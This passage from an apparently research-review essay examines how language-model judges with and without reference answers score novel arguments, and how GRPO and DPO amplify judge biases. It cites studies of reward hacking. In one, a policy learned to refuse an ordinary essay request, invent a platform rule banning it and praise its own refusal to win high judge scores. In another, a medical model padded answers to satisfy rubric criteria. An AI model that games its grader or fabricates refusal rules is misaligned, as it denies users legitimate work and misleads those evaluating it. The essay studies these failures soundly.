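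When experts and models listed the same point, the experts' wording was often harder to satisfy. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs of criteria that made the same or nearly the same point and checked both versions against the same answers. The answers satisfied 81.4% of the experts' versions and 89.4% of the models'. The experts' versions often added a condition, such as the word "honestly" or a double requirement like "suitable and humane". An answer that met only half of a double requirement got no credit, much like the answers that split a conclusion in the test by Kierans and colleagues.

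Broader criteria also have a drawback. After language models rewrote the narrow ones, the scores of all 13 models tested rose by 16.8 to 20.8 points, and the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, met 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten positive criteria, while the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 met 3,956. Small models may reason about ethics better than the original rubrics showed, or the new criteria may be so broad that almost any competent-sounding answer meets them.

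The essays from the MoReBench stress test could help decide between these explanations. If the low-quality essays gained as many points from the rewritten criteria as the high-quality ones, the rewriting would mostly have made the rubrics more lenient.

### Law exams and the assumption of a complete solution

Law exams combine settled rules with questions on which lawyers can reasonably disagree. The 81 cases in *GPBam* come from an exam preparation course in public law at the University of Passau. Each case asks for a full legal opinion, and the model solutions average 7,080 words. Three judges scored every essay, and the researchers used the median score.

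The judges' instructions require an essay to cover every aspect of the model solution in similar detail and reach the same result to earn full marks. It should also have a similar structure and precisely justify any departure. Judges must disregard anything that isn't in the solution unless they are "certain" that it is legally correct and relevant, and must assume that the solution contains everything a perfect answer needs.

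Under this rule, a judge who is 90% confident in an unlisted argument still has to ignore it. This does little harm if the essay also covers the model solution. But an essay that uses the argument in place of part of the solution gets no credit for that part. According to the instructions, an essay that correctly handles two of four sub-points should score about 0.5, so an essay that resolves the other two by a different but valid route could lose up to half the marks if the judge isn't certain about that route.

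Assuming that the reference solution is complete means setting p, the probability that it would include a given sound argument, close to 1. This may be accurate for a question that a statute clearly settles, but it is much less plausible when courts and scholars disagree or when the question is philosophical.

To check the scale, the researchers submitted each model solution as if it were a student's answer, and it scored 100 in all 81 cases. The solution to a different case scored 0. The judges can therefore recognise a perfect match and an irrelevant answer. A more useful check would be to grade a second correct solution to the same case, written by a law teacher who takes a different but defensible view. If it scored 70, the missing 30 points would roughly measure how much the judges reward agreement with the model solution's author.

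There is some evidence on whether the judges rewarded superficial resemblance to the solution. Across 32 models, essay scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the overlap between the provisions cited in the essay and in the solution. This correlation proves little by itself, because better essays would naturally cite more of the relevant law. The researchers also gave seven of the models the text of nearly all the provisions that the solution cites. GPT-oss-120b's essays then cited 36% of those provisions, up from 15%, but its score rose by only 5.9 points out of 100. So the judges can't have given much credit for shared citations alone, though they could still have rewarded other kinds of resemblance.

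The judges may also have scored some wrong answers too highly. Claude Opus 5 regraded 21 of the essays with the same instructions and ranked them in much the same order as the panel, but it gave lower scores to the essays the panel had rated highly. Its explanations mention invented provisions and reversed results, which the panel seems to have penalised less. ProofGrader similarly overrated some flawed proofs.

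No legal expert graded any of the essays, so nobody can say which judge was more accurate. One expert per essay wouldn't settle this either. In a German study of law exams that the researchers cite, many markers graded the same answers, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. An experiment comparing standard solutions with minority views would need several markers per essay just to establish that the two kinds deserved the same mark.

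## Does removing the reference remove the penalty?

The novelty penalty is defined relative to a reference, so removing the reference removes it. But the judge may still score a sound novel argument below a standard one, since it learned the standard arguments in training. It will also miss mistakes that a reference would have exposed.

### What judges miss without an answer key

A judge without a reference does much worse on questions that it couldn't answer itself. Krumdick and colleagues tested this with 160 business and finance questions written and solved by financial professionals, and the 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, with corrected solutions. Six models answered all 200. Each answer got three human verdicts, and the annotators counted it as wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers that had no clear verdict.

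Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test, a judge saw a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. The judge was given either no reference, its own solution as a reference, or a human-written solution as a reference. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own solution | Could answer: human solution | Couldn't answer: no reference | Couldn't answer: own solution | Couldn't answer: human solution |
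|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

These figures come from the paper's first version. A 2026 revision changes GPT-4o's agreement with its own solutions from 0.78 and 0.14 to 0.86 and 0.16, but the pattern is the same.

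On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, a human solution raised its agreement from 0.28 to 0.80. Across all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B with human solutions (0.56) did at least as well as GPT-4o without them (0.47). Writing out a solution first helped the judges on questions they could answer. It lowered agreement for all five judges on questions they couldn't answer, though each drop is within the margin of error. A judge that has written a wrong answer will presumably compare the candidates with it.

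A wrong reference from someone else also makes judges less accurate. Krumdick and colleagues edited the human solutions to reach a false answer while keeping their style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with the annotators was 0.69 with the human solutions, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the edited solutions. Agreement was 0.50 with a solution to an unrelated question, so the extra text didn't cause the drop. With the edited solutions, the judges mostly erred by rejecting correct answers, and they only occasionally identified the mistake and overruled the reference. In philosophy, a reference essay may defend a false conclusion, and a sound essay against that conclusion would risk being rejected in the same way.

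*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), which covers calculations about perovskite solar cells, suggests that a judge without an answer key accepts more wrong answers and does not reject fewer correct ones. With the key, Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of the correct ones. Without it, the judge accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers.

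The false rejection rate without the key follows from the other figures. With the key, the judge marked 25.2% of all answers correct, which, given its two error rates, means that about 20.4% really were. Without the key, it marked 48.4% correct. If x is the share of correct answers it rejected,

0.484 = 0.204 × (1 − x) + 0.796 × 0.457

and x is about 0.41. So removing the key made this judge more lenient with wrong answers and harsher on correct ones. It couldn't do the calculations, and its verdicts were close to guesses.

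Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, report the same generosity in three languages. They first tested each judge's knowledge of the task, then varied whether and where its prompt included a reference answer. Without one, the judges tended to give credit for incorrect answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and comparison with human annotations showed that the changes were generally improvements. The judges in the ProofGrader study were similarly generous to proofs when they had no reference material.

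### Where a reference gets in the way

All these questions have answers that experts can call right or wrong. Where many answers are acceptable, a reference may help much less. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, changed only what a judge saw and measured how well the judge found errors. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on faulty and error-free text, where 0.5 is chance. A reference helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, a judge with a correct reference summary scored 0.552, while a judge with neither the reference nor the article scored 0.565.

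Giving the judge the article made its complaints more precise, but also giving it the reference summary undid 82% of that gain. This is probably because good summaries include different true details, and the judge may mistake a detail for an error when the reference doesn't mention it.

Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend giving judges the material that an answer has to be consistent with, which isn't the same as a model answer. In one of their examples, an assistant claimed that its sources didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this claim found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. Once it had the sources, it pointed to a passage with a price range per square foot.

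Philosophical essays have such source material only where they report what someone else wrote. The study also deserves some caution. Its authors work at a company, Hosho. They recorded their predictions before running the experiments, and 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set, although 50 were in the right direction.

### High scores and frequent ties

When a judge rates one answer at a time without a reference, it tends to give nearly everything a high score. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, took 5,000 prompts from a preference dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Twelve judges rated every response ten times. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically for judging, gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10.

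A rejected response is only the worse of two and may still be good, so that average doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. The judges' frequent ties are a clearer fault. On the ten-point scale, Qwen2.5 70B scored the preferred response higher in 38.9% of pairs, gave both responses the same score in 44.2%, and scored the rejected one higher in 16.9%. Llama 3 70B did better, with ties in about 27% of pairs. Scores also varied from run to run, and even the steadiest judges gave a response its most common score only 70% to 80% of the time.

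Training does not teach the policy to prefer one answer over another with the same score. If sound essays would otherwise all get an 8, a judge that adds half a point for a familiar argument could determine their ranking.

Girrbach and colleagues got finer scores by using the probabilities that the judge assigns to each rating:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10)

A judge's score can be calculated by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. A judge that gives a 60% probability to 8 and 40% to 7 then returns 7.6 instead of 8. Scoring this way raised average accuracy on comparisons by up to 5 percentage points. It would break many ties, but if the judge slightly prefers familiar arguments, the scores would reflect that preference too.

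A policy in training can also learn to write answers that impress the judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) examines models trained on their own reference-free verdicts. This method assumes that a model's verdicts track correctness. Zhou argues that the assumption fails for structural reasons, so better prompts alone might not fix it.

### The reference inside the judge

The strongest evidence that a judge uses its own answer when grading comes from experiments by Lee and colleagues, who replaced the reference answers in four sets of factual questions with wrong ones, either random or plausible. For a question about goalkeepers whose answer was Gianluigi Buffon, a random replacement was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, and a plausible one was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

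For every question, the researchers wrote one response with the original answer and one with the replacement. Each judge graded both responses against both references. Judges were supposed to follow the reference, so when it was Lehmann, they should have accepted "Lehmann" and rejected "Buffon". The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the 13 judges lost when the reference changed.

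| Judge | Science questions, random replacement | Science questions, plausible replacement | General questions, random replacement | General questions, plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 33.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.6 | 15.7 | 24.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 37.3 | 13.0 |
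| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Larger models didn't consistently do better, but the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one.

A further test suggests that the judges' own knowledge is the cause. Lee and colleagues collected questions that a judge answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the replacement. Accuracy then hardly changed, so the judges could follow an incorrect reference as long as they believed it. They were also more likely to follow a replacement that named an obscure person than one that named a famous person, and more likely to follow replacements on facts that change quickly, about which a model's knowledge is probably less firm.

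Instructions helped only a little. A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on science questions with random replacements from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2, apparently because the reasoning drew on what the model had already learned. With plausible replacements, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8.

A judge that relies on its own answer even when given a different one presumably also does so when given no reference, and its answer would then act as an implicit reference. For the experience machine, that answer would probably be the standard argument, since the tests by Kierans and colleagues suggest that models know textbook arguments well. The effect of quickly changing facts also suggests that a judge's beliefs are firmest on subjects where the material has stayed the same for decades.

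Consistent with this account, Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The difference was particularly large with no reference or with the judge's own solution as the reference. A model's wrong answer is likely to agree with what the model believes while judging, so it passes the comparison with the implicit reference. Using a human solution as the reference reduced this favouritism. Removing the human reference could therefore replace a bias toward encyclopedia answers with a bias toward the judge's own habitual answers.

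### Why facts don't settle the matter for arguments

Lee and colleagues studied only factual questions, and their result might not carry over to arguments. Only one name can be right in a case like Columbus and Cleveland, while the friend argument and the standard one can both be sound. When the judges ignored the reference, they also broke their instructions in favour of true answers, and a judge with the same tendency might credit an argument because it is sound.

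Familiarity could even count against the standard argument. A judge very familiar with Nozick's thought experiment is also familiar with the usual objections to it. It may have no stock objections to the friend argument, and so may find fewer faults in it.

Researchers could find out by comparing two judges. Each judge would first answer the question about hedonism, say, 50 times without seeing any essays. Suppose that judge A often produces the friend argument and judge B never does, while both produce the standard one. Both judges would then score the same two essays with no reference. If each judge favours what it would have written itself, then

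(A's friend score − A's standard score) − (B's friend score − B's standard score)

should be positive on average over many such cases. The quality of the essays cancels out because both judges read the same ones, so experts wouldn't have to certify that the two arguments are equally sound. The result would show whether a judge marks down arguments that it wouldn't have thought of.

### Majority opinion and cited authority

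Judges may also respond to other people's opinions when an essay or a note attached to it reveals them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added such cues to answers to 4,500 questions and had seven judges score them from 1 to 10. One note claimed that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. This note lowered the average score from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge with the most detailed results, by 1.56 points, although the answer was unchanged.

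Favourable cues did not raise scores by a similar amount. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered Llama's scores by about half a point. Adding a plausible academic citation changed them by only 0.02 points on average, with small gains on medical questions and small losses on others. All seven judges showed the same imbalance. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by an average of between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B), while favourable cues had much smaller effects.

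These results give little support to the worry that judges reward essays for citing famous philosophers. An essay on the standard argument can cite Nozick, while the friend essay may have nobody to cite, but Llama's figures suggest this would make only a slight difference. Mentions of disapproval are a bigger concern. A careful author of an unusual argument might write that most philosophers would reject one of its premises, and a judge might react to that as it did to the note about reviewers. An essay that repeats a popular position would seldom need such a sentence.

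This is an extrapolation, because the note described readers' reactions to the answer, not philosophers' opinions of a view. The questions came from collections such as school science tests and medical research questions, and most have definite answers. A developer can remove notes about earlier reviews from a judge's prompt, but an essay's remarks about its critics are part of what the judge has to grade.

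### Human reviewers and original research

Expert reviewers of research proposals work without a reference answer, and they may still mark down new ideas. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a research university and assigned proposals to evaluators at random. In 2,130 evaluations, highly novel proposals received lower scores. Evaluators were also harsher on proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the weaknesses. A judge familiar with the objections to a standard argument might likewise grade that argument more harshly.

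The experiment can't show that the novel proposals were as good as the others. Random assignment rules out stricter evaluators as the reason for their lower scores, but an untried combination of ideas may be less likely to work, and part of the lower score could be a fair estimate of that risk.

Studies of journals have found the opposite. *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined submissions to 49 journals and measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in each reference list were. The most novel fifth of the papers were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Papers that mostly cited conventional combinations were also more likely to be accepted, by 16.3 points, so a familiar setting seems to help a new idea. Journal reviewers evaluate finished work, whereas the grant evaluators had to guess whether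 a project would succeed. A judge grading a complete argument is more like the journal reviewer.

Human reviewers seem to share the judges' uneven response to other people's opinions. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues let grant evaluators see others' scores and revise their own. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. If one reviewer dislikes a novel proposal and another likes it, sharing their scores would tend to lower the total.

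### When does each design make fewer errors?

Deciding whether to give a judge a reference means weighing false rejections against false acceptances. The invented rates below are for judges that label each essay sound or unsound. In this example, the reference helps the judge with standard essays and unsound ones, but makes it reject many more sound novel essays.

| Kind of essay | Error | With a reference | Without a reference |
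|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, standard | False rejection | 5% | 10% |
| Sound, novel | False rejection | 60% | 25% |
| Unsound | False acceptance | 10% | 40% |

The better design depends on what the policy writes. This table applies those rates to 1,000 essays from three imagined policies.

| Policy | Sound standard essays | Sound novel essays | Unsound essays | Errors with a reference | Errors without a reference |
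|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 260 | 40 | 700 | 107 | 316 |
| Strong but conventional | 760 | 40 | 200 | 82 | 166 |
| Strong and varied | 400 | 400 | 200 | 280 | 220 |

For the weak policy, most of the risk comes from unsound essays, and the reference prevents about two thirds of the errors. For the strong and varied policy, the judge makes fewer mistakes without a reference. In a batch of 200 unsound and 800 sound essays, the judge makes equally many mistakes with or without a reference when 250 of the sound essays are novel.

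Overall accuracy is most misleading for the conventional policy. The reference halves the number of errors, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would keep it, but the judge rejects 24 of the 40 sound novel essays with the reference and only 10 without it.

Which judge is better also depends on whether every error counts equally. For the varied policy, the judge with a reference makes 260 false rejections and 20 false acceptances, and the judge without one makes 140 and 80. If a false acceptance does more than twice as much harm as a false rejection, the reference is the better option even here. That weighting might suit medical advice, where an unsound answer could injure someone, but not a search for new philosophical arguments, where people will read the best candidates anyway.

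Real judges may not face this trade-off. Qwen3-14B made more errors of both kinds on the solar cell questions without the answer key, and the news summaries show that a reference does not always help a judge find errors. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, the references were reliable when an answer matched them, and most errors came from gaps in the reference lists. A grader could therefore trust a match and look for other evidence when an answer doesn't match. For a novel argument, that means assessing the reasoning itself.

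## What does a reference-based reward teach a model?

A reader who disagrees with a judge's score can ignore it, but a training algorithm uses every score to change how often the model writes similar answers. The size of the change depends on both the score and the other answers to the same question.

### One unusual essay among sixteen

GRPO turns each answer's difference from its group's average reward into an advantage:

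advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The further the advantage is from zero, the more training raises or lowers the answer's probability.

Suppose a policy writes sixteen sound essays on the experience machine. Fifteen give the standard argument, and a reference-guided judge scores each of them 0.80. The sixteenth gives the friend argument and gets 0.50. The mean is 0.781 and the standard deviation is 0.0726, so the advantages are

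standard essays: (0.800 − 0.781) / 0.0726 = +0.26

friend essay: (0.500 − 0.781) / 0.0726 = −3.87

Training pushes the friend essay down fifteen times as hard as it pushes each standard essay up.

A smaller gap between the scores wouldn't help. If the fifteen standard essays tie and the friend essay scores d lower, the friend essay is 15d/16 below the mean, and the standard deviation is √15 × d/16. Dividing the first by the second cancels d and leaves an advantage of −√15, or about −3.87. A score of 0.79 would therefore penalize the friend essay as much as a score of 0.50. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GRPO that adds a small constant to the denominator, but this matters only when the gap is tiny.

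If the judge liked the friend essay slightly better than the others and scored it 0.81, the same arithmetic would give it an advantage of +3.87. GRPO itself has no bias against novelty, but when the other answers tie, it magnifies any small preference the judge has.

Judges do give many ties, as the tests by Girrbach and colleagues found, but fifteen identical scores would be unusual. If the standard essays have a standard deviation of s among themselves, and the friend essay scores d below their average, its advantage is

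−√15 × d / √(d² + 16s²)

| Spread among the standard essays (s) | Friend essay 0.30 lower | Friend essay 0.05 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.87 | −3.87 |
| 0.01 | −3.84 | −3.02 |
| 0.05 | −3.22 | −0.94 |
| 0.10 | −2.32 | −0.48 |
| 0.20 | −1.36 | −0.24 |

When scores have a spread of 0.10, a deduction of 0.05 is hard to notice in any one group, and several standard essays will probably score lower than the friend essay. Over thousands of groups, though, the random variation averages out, leaving the effect of the deduction.

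When fewer essays in a group make a low-scoring argument, each of them gets a larger penalty. If four of the sixteen essays gave the friend argument and everything else tied, each of those four would have an advantage of −1.73. With eight, it would be −1. But an argument that the policy produces once in a hundred attempts is missing from 85% of groups of sixteen, and those groups have no direct effect on it. GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can shift the probability of each word, so a single bad score can't eliminate an argument.

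Some trainers don't divide by the standard deviation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses one such variant, Dr. GRPO, which would give the friend essay an advantage of −0.28 for a gap of 0.30 and −0.05 for a gap of 0.05. A small bias then has a small effect on each update, but always in the same direction.

The long-run effect of a small, consistent reward gap depends on whether training penalizes the policy for drifting from the original model, as many trainers do. Without a penalty, the policy maximizes its reward by always writing the highest-scoring kind of answer, so any consistent gap would remove the friend argument if training went on long enough. With a penalty of strength β on the plain reward, the optimal policy multiplies the original odds of the friend argument by exp(−d/β), where d is the gap. If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.30 cuts the odds to a twentieth,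 and a gap of 0.05 cuts them to about three fifths.

DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, also doesn't account for the size of the gap between them. Shi and colleagues sampled five answers to each instruction, had the judge compare all ten possible pairs, and trained the model to prefer the answer with the best record to the one with the worst. A friend essay that narrowly lost to four standard essays would become the rejected answer, just as a terrible essay would. If it came second, third or fourth, it would not be used in training.

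### Do references improve the trained model?

References have mostly improved the scores of trained models. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations for which physicians wrote grading criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 of the conversations, using a different kind of reward in each run, and held out another 1,000 for testing.

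| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating, no reference | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference | 35.9% |

Adding a reference raised the score by 7.8 points with plain ratings but only 3.9 points with rubrics. Rubrics written without a reference did about as well as plain ratings with one, so much of the benefit seems to come from stating what a good answer needs. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without references, the score was 34.2%, which suggests that a better rubric writer can replace part of what a reference supplies.

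Small differences in these scores may be noise. Elsewhere in the paper, a model trained on reference-based rubrics, apparently in the same way, scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and on the benchmark, so a policy could have gotten an inflated score by learning which answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

The more surprising results come from *ARES*. Li and colleagues had language models turn web documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and its own rubric. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same questions with four different rewards and tested it on seven benchmarks. The last column of the table is the average without IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required length, keyword or format.

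| Reward used in training | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of all seven | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 44.43 | 38.84 | 34.20 | 49.53 | 52.08 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 45.97 | 39.19 | 45.66 | 51.79 | 52.81 |
| Similarity to the reference answer | 50.13 | 37.12 | 10.54 | 46.25 | 52.20 |
| Rubric for each question | 41.45 | 38.24 | 54.88 | 52.69 | 52.32 |

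Rewarding similarity to the reference gave the best HealthBench score and the worst overall average. Almost all of the difference in the averages comes from IFEval. Without IFEval, the averages for the four rewards are within a point of one another, and the general rubric has the highest.

The policy scored only 10.54 on IFEval, while a model trained on the source documents without reinforcement learning scored 39.39. The policy may have learned to write answers like the references, whatever format the prompt asked for. This is the clearest sign in these training results that rewarding resemblance can narrow what a model does, although it concerns formatting, not arguments.

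The two studies also had conflicting results for rubrics. On HealthBench, Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics for each question did better than direct ratings, while Li and colleagues found the opposite. One possible reason is that Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench conversations, so their rubrics covered the same kind of question as the test.

Shi and colleagues studied both the judges and the models those judges trained. Across 11 judges, agreement with human preferences was 79.1% with RefEval and 72.3% with a standard prompt from earlier work. Weak judges improved most. Llama-3-8B went from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.2% to 85.9%. The judges also agreed with one another more often with references (81.4%) than without them (76.6%). Some of that agreement could come from shared mistakes, in which case a panel of judges using the same reference would do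 little to protect a novel argument from being wrongly penalized.

The researchers first taught two models to imitate reference answers from DeepSeek-V3. Each model then judged its own answers, with or without the references, and learned from its choices through DPO. The researchers tested the trained models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Model and benchmark | Judge without references | Judge with references | Gain |
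|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | 67.5 | 73.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 53.8 | 58.7 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 65.1 | 70.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 71.8 | 74.1 | 2.3 |

The smallest gain is within the margin of error. A separate reward model that used no references also brought Llama-3-8B to similar scores, 73.9 and 58.6. Rewarding word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE, gave only 56.4 on AlpacaEval, well below the score from using the judge without references.

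Both models gained substantially on coding and maths. On creative tasks, Llama-3-8B still gained a good deal but Qwen2.5-7B gained less. Shi and colleagues suggest that references are harder to use well on open-ended tasks, and that Qwen2.5-7B lacked the necessary training. Because the models' results differed on creative tasks, it is hard to predict the effect on philosophical essays.

### Could these benchmarks detect a loss of novel arguments?

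HealthBench probably couldn't show that a model had stopped making unexpected arguments. It gives credit for points that physicians listed, so a policy that replaced every unexpected argument with an expected one would score higher.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are more open to novel answers, because a judge could prefer one to GPT-4's. But the judge sees only one of the policy's answers at a time, so a policy that always gives the same good argument on a question can win as often as one that gives ten different good arguments. Few of the prompts call for a philosophical argument.

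The way researchers generate test answers can also hide the loss. Gunjal and colleagues generated theirs by taking the model's most probable next word at every step. Suppose a model used the friend argument in 10% of its essays before training and never afterwards. The essay this method produces would very likely be the standard one both before and after training, so the model's benchmark score wouldn't change.

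Benchmarks of this kind can miss even a loss that users would notice immediately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's own criteria for each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which measure whether the response makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

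When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text. Length wasn't the whole problem, since cutting the answers by 42% didn't change the second score.

The researchers blame the way rubrics add up points. Each criterion earns a fixed number of points however hard it is to satisfy, so a policy can make up for a missing decision by satisfying easier criteria. To check this, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

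A philosophy rubric could have the same weakness. If a criterion rewards each mention, a policy might learn to name six objections to hedonism in a sentence each without developing any of them.

The damage varied by subject. Two judges that saw no rubric compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. On medical questions, they preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs. On writing tasks, both almost always preferred the trained one. On science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so these judgments don't show whether training helped there.

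*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar reversal, with a panel of three leading models as judges. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges that used it preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Using a stronger judge during training made the model less likely to earn credit for criteria it hadn't met, but couldn't fix what the rubric left out.

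*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) split rubrics into separate aspects of quality and found that some got worse as the total score rose. Policies favoured the aspects that many criteria covered. Where no criterion covered an aspect, the reward and the real quality diverged. A rubric drawn from an encyclopedia entry would seldom include a criterion for originality, so a model trained on it could easily lose that quality.

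### Answers that fool the judge

A policy may also find answers that the judge rates highly but no sensible reader would accept. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this experimentally in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated one model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. They then used each judge to train three policies with GRPO, without reference answers.

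When the judges didn't reason, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and a penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it.

Policies trained by the reasoning judges also got steadily higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, and those scores rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. Liu and colleagues found out why by reading the answers of one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, claimed that the platform's rules forbade essays, and printed a line that made the response seem finished. It then added a note praising the refusal and made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had requested. It used this strategy in all of the roughly 100 answers the researchers checked.

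The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1. The researchers rewrote the prompt for gpt-oss-120b several times to warn against this strategy, but the strategy still worked. The other two policies didn't do as well on Arena-Hard, so the trick's success depends partly on the model being trained.

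The experiment also shows that a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy. Liu and colleagues gave a non-reasoning judge a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each question. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 0.42 to 0.61 before fine-tuning and from 0.88 to 0.90 afterward, but policies trained with them still learned to exploit the judge. The rise from 72.3% to 79.1% that Shi and colleagues measured is therefore only indirect evidence about training. Their scores after training are more informative, although those also came from model judges.

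A reference answer might have stopped this trick, because a fake refusal looks nothing like an essay on good habits, but nobody tested that in this experiment. If it worked, that would be a real benefit of references. However, it would work by penalising answers that look unlike the reference, and those include the friend essay.

Grading the policy with a second judge throughout training can reveal exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a stronger judge from a different model family to regrade the policy's answers every 20 steps, and looked for a growing gap between the two judges' scores, since a constant gap could mean only that one judge is stricter. This method can miss a novelty penalty. If both judges work from the same rubric or reference, they may both mark the friend essay down, and the gap won't grow.

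### Does the model's output become less varied?

No published study seems to have measured whether training on comparisons with reference answers makes a model's arguments less varied or less original. The closest measurements come from models trained on other rewards.

Motwani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories and tracked its entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible next words. With a fixed rubric, entropy fell to 73% of its starting value, and the stories repeated phrases more often. With the researchers' own method, it fell only to 93%. That method has a judge compare stories in pairs, and every 100 steps it adds a new criterion to the rubric and gives it half the total weight. When the researchers kept the comparisons but stopped adding criteria, entropy fell to 83% within 300 steps.

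Three annotators preferred the new method's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, so a model can improve without losing most of its variety. The researchers wrote the rubric by hand, without reference answers, so a fixed target, such as a rubric or a reference answer, may be enough to narrow a model's writing.

Entropy concerns words, and a model can express one argument in many ways. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) draws this distinction for mathematics, where two solutions may differ in their wording or in their whole approach. The two kinds of variety can move in opposite directions, so measuring only the wording can mislead. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 outputs per prompt from models in the Olmo 3 family at each stage of training. In one line of models, the variety of wording in stories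 rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Karouzos and colleagues also worked out which stage of training removed the variety of meaning. The figures are shares of the original model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Stage | Line trained on two models' reasoning | Line trained on broader data |
|---|---|---|
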